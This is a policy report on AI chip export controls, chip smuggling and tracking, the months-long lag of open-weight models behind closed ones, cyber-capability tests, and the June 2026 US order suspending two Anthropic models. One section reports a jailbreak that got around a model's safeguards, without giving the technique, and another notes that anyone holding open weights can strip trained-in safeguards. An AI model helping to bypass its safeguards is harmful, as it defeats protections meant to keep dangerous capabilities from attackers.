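Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. Megaspeed installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and others. Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was Chinese. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

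BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aimed to close this gap from 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know will provide "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies. Centres that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned. The first rule exempts computing for shopping and social media recommendations.

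BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. In 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1. A Chinese developer could still rent enough chips for a substantial model without anyone needing a licence. It could not simply combine several such sites, because BIS counts data centres together if their operators network them to work as one.

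Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put loans on hold. They also note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

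### What Chinese developers lost

Epoch AI estimates that China had nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8 to 9 percent of the world's AI compute, and that smuggling had added more than half to what China bought legally or made itself. China accounted for about 19 percent of Nvidia's data centre sales while Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 there, according to Epoch AI. The two percentages measure different things, and the first leaves out rented chips, but the comparison suggests that the controls kept a lot of compute from Chinese developers.

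The chips that got through also cost more, so a fixed budget bought less compute. Smuggled servers often sold for one and a half to two times the maker's price, and one dealer sold a consignment worth about $50 million for $103 million.

Huawei's Ascend AI chips were a partial substitute. The company aimed to make 400,000 of them in 2025, but according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, these were insufficient for frontier training because many were defective and the supply was split among many developers.

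Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the roughly tenfold gap in compute between the leading American and Chinese developers had not changed much, though the gap in compute for individual training runs had grown somewhat. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. The controls are only part of the cause, since American companies were sharply raising their spending anyway and Beijing itself restricted imports of the H20.

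### Why chips leak less than files

Smugglers can't copy chips the way people copy songs or model weights. If all 660,000 H100-equivalents had been H100s in eight-chip servers, smugglers would have had to move 82,500 servers. Someone has to build, buy, ship and power each server, and every step leaves records. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments, so smuggling is easier to detect than to stop in time.

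Chips leak mainly through middlemen. BIS can inspect Nvidia but not every reseller and cloud company in Southeast Asia. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted chips through Southeast Asian ports and purchases by Chinese universities. Epoch AI's count of diverted chips includes 2,400 from a broker's $120 million order, even though the order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff.

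Smugglers also benefit because selling the chips is legal inside China. Dealers can advertise openly, and some buyers leave records of their purchases. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

### Training across scattered sites

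Kembery worried that developers might train a model across many sites, each too small to notice. A 90-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. If those chips were spread over 80 sites of 40 each, every site would draw about 50 kilowatts, too little for any satellite to detect.

The difficulty is communication, because in ordinary training all the chips work on the same model and combine their adjustments after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, they must exchange 40 gigabytes each time. Sending this much over a connection of one gigabit a second would take more than five minutes, while the step itself may take seconds.

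In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo that avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites average their changes and start again from the result. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. The company cut the traffic 400-fold by exchanging changes only every 100 steps and sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32. The same reduction would cut the five minutes per step in the example above to less than a second.

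The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so each operation tends to improve it less as more sites join. The runs have also been small. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B's developers described it in March 2026 as the largest run of this kind. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which at six FLOP per weight per token took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1 and a twentieth of the European threshold.

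Scattering the chips hides them from satellites, but the developer still has to get them. It therefore weakens rules that depend on finding large sites much more than it weakens export controls.

### Inference and the bitcoin comparison

Running a trained model needs no such coordination, because separate copies can answer separate requests without communicating. A Chinese dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 40 chips per copy, that is enough for five to seven copies of a large model, so even small-scale smuggling can supply enough chips to run one.

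China's ban on bitcoin mining gives some idea of how well a government can find small sites that use a lot of electricity. Mining machines earn bitcoin by making enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and like copies of a finished AI model, they can work separately. In May 2021 the Chinese government ordered a crackdown, and provinces closed mines and cut off their electricity.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where Bitcoin mining takes place from the internet addresses of miners in several large pools. By its figures, China's share of the world's mining power fell from 44 percent in May 2021 to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent in September. In January 2022 it was 21 percent, second to the United States at 38 percent. Miners could not have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that miners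 had kept working behind foreign internet addresses and later became less careful about hiding, so China's share probably never fell to zero.

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining cut the country's share of mining by about half. Much of the lost mining moved abroad, so mining worldwide recovered within months. Some mining continued in China even though the government controls the electricity grid and has wide police powers. Forty H100s draw about as much power as fifteen mining machines, so private copies of an AI model running on them would be at least as hard to find as those machines. But China's miners already had their machines when the ban began, and a country that cannot import AI chips has fewer to hide.

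### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and now due to go into the defence bill, would make the Commerce Department require tracking of advanced chips after they leave the United States. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options in the draft: inspections of data centres, statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves.

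The time a chip takes to answer a signal can prove that it is near a known place. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

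Someone could still try to extract the key, much as crackers attacked copy protection on machines they owned. If every chip has its own key, extracting one compromises only that chip, but a flaw in the software could compromise them all. A smuggler can also leave a chip offline. The authorities would notice the missing replies but wouldn't know where the chip had gone.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track the chips. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. That could help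 find missing chips, but auditors can't tell from a chip's location who is renting it.

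## Open-weight models and how far they trail, 2023 to 2026

Tracking a chip does not limit access to a model trained on it once the developer has published the model. Since 2023, developers in the United States, Europe and China have released hundreds of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these can usually do what the best closed models could do some months earlier. This lag is how long a closed developer or a government can control a new ability before it becomes available to everyone.

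### What a download contains

Most of the download is the weights, split into files that total from a few gigabytes to several terabytes. A small configuration file describes how the network's layers fit together, another lists the tokens into which the model splits text, and a licence sets out what the user may do. Free programs can read these files and run the model. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. Open source is much rarer among leading models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. Someone with the weights can therefore run, study and change the model, but can't rebuild it from scratch or check what it learned from.

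The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, repair a weak safeguard, ban a customer or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses all these options when it publishes the weights, because people can share copies and run them on machines that nobody monitors. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. The developer can later delete its own files and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

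### From LLaMA to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Meta had been sending the files to outsiders it could not supervise, which made LLaMA more like the DVD keys than a trade secret. In July Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

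These early models were far behind. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into one score, with the best result of each period set at 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, scored 86. That December, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1, close to the 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, most of the leading open models came from China, helped partly by distillation. Alibaba released Qwen, Moonshot released Kimi, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released GLM. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally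 beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Fable 5. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, open models had not been so close to the frontier since R1.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came even closer when Moonshot launched it in October. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55 on its Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5, which cost twice as much, scored 58. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. American companies have also returned to open weights. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in the summer, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

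A company may still gain from giving its model away. Releasing K3 lets Moonshot spread it far beyond the company's own computers, which matters to a developer short of chips. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models in the hope of selling more chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

### How to measure the lag

The usual way to measure an open model's lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high and count the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the first publicly available closed model to score at least that high was Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. The lag at release was 71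 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for K3 and 175 for Ergo.

After an open release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December.

The method can also understate how far an open model trails. Llama 3.1's 71-day lag is counted from 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was well ahead of Llama 3.1 on SemiAnalysis's scale, by 9.5 points. An open model that narrowly beat the closed models before GPT-4o would get the same 71 days as one that equalled GPT-4o.

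Measuring the gap in points avoids this problem, but the gap then jumps whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, about six points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost eight points. The scores are also uncertain. The range for K2.6 runs from 148.4, below the score of GPT-5, released the previous August, to 159.3, about the score of GPT-5.5 Pro. An estimate averaged over many models is therefore much more reliable than one for a single model.

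Any such lag measures the age of the closed models that today's best open model has matched. Open models may take more or less time to match today's closed leaders.

### The estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI averaged the lag of open-weight models on its index, which combines many benchmarks, and it did so again in May 2026 for models released since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of visual reasoning based on photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. An analysis of 17 benchmarks from 2026 separated tests with public questions from those with private ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing office, examined Z.ai's June 2026 model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI and Barry measured only hacking skill in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

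| Estimate | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Software, science and mathematics | 6 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
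| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, models from 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla made a similar estimate from the length of the tasks that models can finish, and put the lag at about 4.4 months. Closed models were doubling that length every 5.5 months, so they could finish tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could (2^(4.4/5.5)).

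### Public and private tests

The 17-benchmark analysis set thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and R1 passed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The researchers rejected cases where an untested model would probably have changed the result, with Claude Opus 4.7 making most of the initial judgements. About 110 crossings remained.

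The lag was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. This is probably because developers of open models train on material that resembles the published questions, or fail to remove those questions from their training data. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On GPQA, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 90.9. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 60.7. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as roughly between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

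Open-weight models also trailed closed ones in a test on real work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as building data tools and drafting short reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). No model was reliably good enough, but the open-weight models had trouble even with well-defined tasks that suited the closed ones.

Private tests may still overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make a model perform slightly worse. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score. The lag in general ability is probably longer than the three or four months on Epoch AI's index, but the eight to ten months found in private tests may be too high.

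### Hacking tests

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which ranged from problems for people with some technical background to ones for experts with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

AISI also ran each model ten times against a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such networks than narrow tasks. The networks also have no defenders, and attackers face no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models,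 so it may have slightly underestimated them.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the next round of tests on the same network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved full control of its target, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. A lag measured in months can therefore hide a large difference in what an attacker could do.

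Barry's estimate of six to seven months looks longer than AISI's mainly because he counted back from October 2026. GLM-5.3, the best open model on his index, scored 160. The first closed models to score higher came out in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Counting back from that release, as Raschka and AISI do, gives a lag of between four and five months. Some of the scores on Epoch AI's hacking index come from only a few tests, so the difference between four months and six means little.

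### Unreleased models and the direction of the trend

The estimates also depend on which closed models count. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's hacking index includes it, but Raschka counted only models available to the public. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its real lead over open developers is three months longer than the gap between release dates. The release date is still the right one to use for estimating when the public will get an ability.

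Analysts disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and was between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. The findings differ partly because DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within a month of each other, and the trend falls if it starts with V3 but rises if it starts with R1.

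The trend is also a poor guide to the future. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but also found that the average lag over 18 tests had stayed just under five months. On that date, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure.

### Copying a model and running it

The hardware an open model needs depends mainly on its size, because its weights must stay in fast memory while it runs. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of this memory. The table is based on assumptions of one byte per weight, an internet connection of one gigabit a second and a price of $25,000 per H100.

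| Model | Weights | Time to download | H100s needed to hold the weights | Price of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 4 minutes | 1 | $25,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 43 minutes | 4 | $100,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.5 hours | 9 | $225,000 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 2.2 hours | 13 | $325,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 6.2 hours | 35 | $875,000 |

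Each model needs more memory than this, because the computer also has to store the text it is working on. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* reports that Inkling uses only 41 billion of its weights for each token. The next token may need different ones, so all 975 billion have to be quickly accessible.

Users can shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight instead of two and reproduced Z.ai's published scores. At half a byte per weight, Gemma's weights would take about 16 gigabytes and fit on a gaming graphics card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer card match frontier models' performance within a year or less.

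If the strongest open models trail by about four months and models small enough to run at home trail by up to twelve, the need for costly hardware delays home users by perhaps another eight months. This figure is rough because the two estimates come from different periods. Small models also tend to know fewer facts, as DeepSeek's small versions of R1 did.

Many users don't need the hardware, because hosting companies run open models for paying customers. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A host can refuse a suspicious customer, but the customer can try another host or rent chips and run the model privately.

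### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot did this with material on cyberattacks before releasing K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent. Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 points, so Moonshot's precaution cut the gain by about a sixth. The rest probably came from better programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without spoiling the product. The method may work better for dangers that depend on particular facts, such as the properties of a pathogen, because a developer can identify the documents that contain them. Unlike safeguards added later, it requires anyone who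 wants the missing knowledge to find the data and pay for the training.

### Benefits and risks

Open weights let a hospital or a bank run a model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. Users can adapt the model to a narrow task, and the developer can't change or withdraw it later. Some safety research requires access to the weights, and AISI uses open models for part of its research. Mozilla cites speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a small model that East African farmers use to diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal.

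On Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60 percent as much. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive work. That threatens closed developers' income, which is a reason to read their warnings about open models with some care. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

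Hacking is the clearest case of a real risk. Claude Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and Anthropic gave it to trusted defenders in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar skills available to everyone. Z.ai had also recognised the danger. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company would hold the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Selected security partners took part in the evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

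Those months of warning help only if the fixes reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 worked out from published fixes how to attack six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. By October, according to Mantell and Stewart, the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's hacking index, 11 points above GLM-5.3, so defenders with access to those models still had stronger tools.

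Defenders can use open models too. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In the same article, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this argument overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

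Defenders are at an even greater disadvantage in biology. Four months is long enough to update a browser, but the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to their first authorisation.

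## Attempts to restrict access to models and weights in 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off access to its two newest models, and within hours nobody in the world could use them. Officials cannot cut off access this way once people have downloaded a model's weights. For the rest of the year they argued over what they could do about models with downloadable weights, such as testing them before release, blacklisting their developers or banning them.

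### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations that defend software. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

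According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a prompting technique that gets around the model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few simple software flaws. In its tests, weaker models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in the report.

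According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics and the company had received only verbal evidence. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order did not keep anyone from the ability that had worried the government, though the company had an obvious interest in that result.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them. Bove (2026) called the outcome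 a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic could take each of these steps because it controlled the servers that held the weights. It could cut off every user, readmit a chosen few, and change the safeguards for everyone before reopening the service. Moonshot could do none of this to people running their own copy of a Kimi model.

The order also affected Americans as much as the foreigners Commerce aimed it at, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. Checking customers' identity when they sign up would solve that problem and make such orders easier to issue. A government can sometimes get what it wants without an order, since there are so few leading developers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

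### Whether using a model counts as an export

Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence and requires no public consultation. Commerce relied on the concept of a deemed export, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's country.

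The weights fit this idea best, because whoever has them has the technology. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would affect only foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce could also try to control particular answers, such as those containing information needed to build hacking tools. The June order went much further and covered any use of the models. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on an American server, so the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to cover such use.

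Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for treating access as an export weak. Under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and someone typing questions into Fable sees neither its code nor its weights. The Commerce Department might answer that a rival can distil the model from its replies. But in the similar case of ordinary software, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

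That comparison probably understates the threat from distillation, which can give a rival much of a model's ability without the weights. Still, it is more an argument for Congress to change the law than evidence that the law already covers the case. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

### Where export law could still affect weights

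US export regulations mostly exempt software that is already widely available, for much the same reason that the government never challenged the printed source code of PGP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) followed this principle. It would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained on 10²⁶ operations or more, but it excluded open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them online. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its name from this result.

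The exclusion makes sense as a way to avoid pointless rules, since a licence cannot keep a buyer from a file that is free to download, but it makes less sense as a way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The table compares the points where a government might act.

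| Where a rule applies | Who has to obey | What it could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | A few developers | Stop or delay a release | Developers in other countries |
| Hosting companies and download sites | A few large firms | Cut off users without their own hardware | Foreign hosts and existing copies |
| Suppliers of a named developer | Sellers of chips and cloud services | Slow the developer's next model | Weights already published |
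| Users | Anyone with a copy | Deter large companies | Private copies |

A rule for hosts would affect large models most. Kimi K3's weights fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips, so most people who want to use the full model need a host. They can move to a foreign host, but some won't bother. The rule would hardly affect a model that fits on a gaming card, because people can run it themselves.

American hosts have many customers to lose. An article in Lawfare, a site on national security law, reports that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In 2026 they had roughly 61 percent of use among the top models there. OpenRouter's customers like to compare and switch models, so the share among all AI users must be much lower.

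A licence rule for the weights themselves would be more burdensome. According to an analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. The rule would also do little to prevent misuse by Americans.

### The exemption from testing

A developer can fix an open-weight model for everyone who will use it only before publishing it. The Trump administration's new review of frontier models nevertheless reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the review was supposed to be voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it remained unclear which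 models the framework covered.

If the reports are right, the government reviews models that a company can withdraw but not those with public weights, which nobody can withdraw. Anthropic fixed Fable 5 within weeks of its release. If it had published the weights, the original version would have stayed in circulation permanently.

One argument for the exemption is that American open-weight models compete with Chinese ones. If a review discouraged American developers from publishing, as another article on Just Security suggests restrictions in general do, users abroad would turn to Chinese models. This is a fair objection to a slow or unpredictable licence, but not to a short test. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on safety, and it was still one of the strongest open models of the year.

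Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights.

Companies that benefit from open models had already organised to defend them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models, and Meta had published its own. The exemption came soon afterwards, though the letter may not have caused it.

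### Chinese developers and the Entity List

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American firms need a licence to supply a listed company with controlled goods, software or technology, and the government usually refuses to grant one. In June 2026 a panel of government departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

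The threats resumed after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, accused the company of large-scale covert distillation of American models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, recounts that he also said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". Moonshot published K3's weights a few days later, on 27 July.

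Commerce had already added one of the leading Chinese developers, Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025, and the company went on to publish GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. In November 2026 Commerce added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies tied to Megaspeed, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reported. It listed them because of the risk that they would divert chips, not because of open weights. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce did not state in the rule that any diversion took place.

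Adding a developer to the US Entity List does not remove its published weights from circulation, so the effect depends on what the developer still needs from American suppliers. Z.ai's experience since 2025 suggests that a developer can work around a listing for some time.

Cutting off computing power and distillation may work better. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion weights. One of them blamed the delay partly on American developers' better safeguards against distillation. The new rule on overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing.

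Those forecasts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's assumes a total cut-off, which the rule does not impose. Z.ai has also found a partial workaround. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. If the gap between Chinese releases lengthens, the measures will have delayed new open models without any rule on weights.

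### How a ban would work

The leading American laboratories or their supporters press the administration several times a year to outlaw open-weight models, according to a source quoted by Axios (cited in Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

A ban on publishing model weights would be easiest to enforce against American developers, because there are few of them and they have a lot to lose. To restrict Chinese models, the government would have to act against American hosts, download sites and business users. Large companies would mostly obey because they keep records and fear audits, as software publishers found when they pursued unlicensed copies. But someone determined to have a model could get it from a foreign site or by torrent, which is how LLaMA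 spread in 2023, and run it on rented or private machines. The ban would therefore work best against large companies, which are the users governments worry about least.

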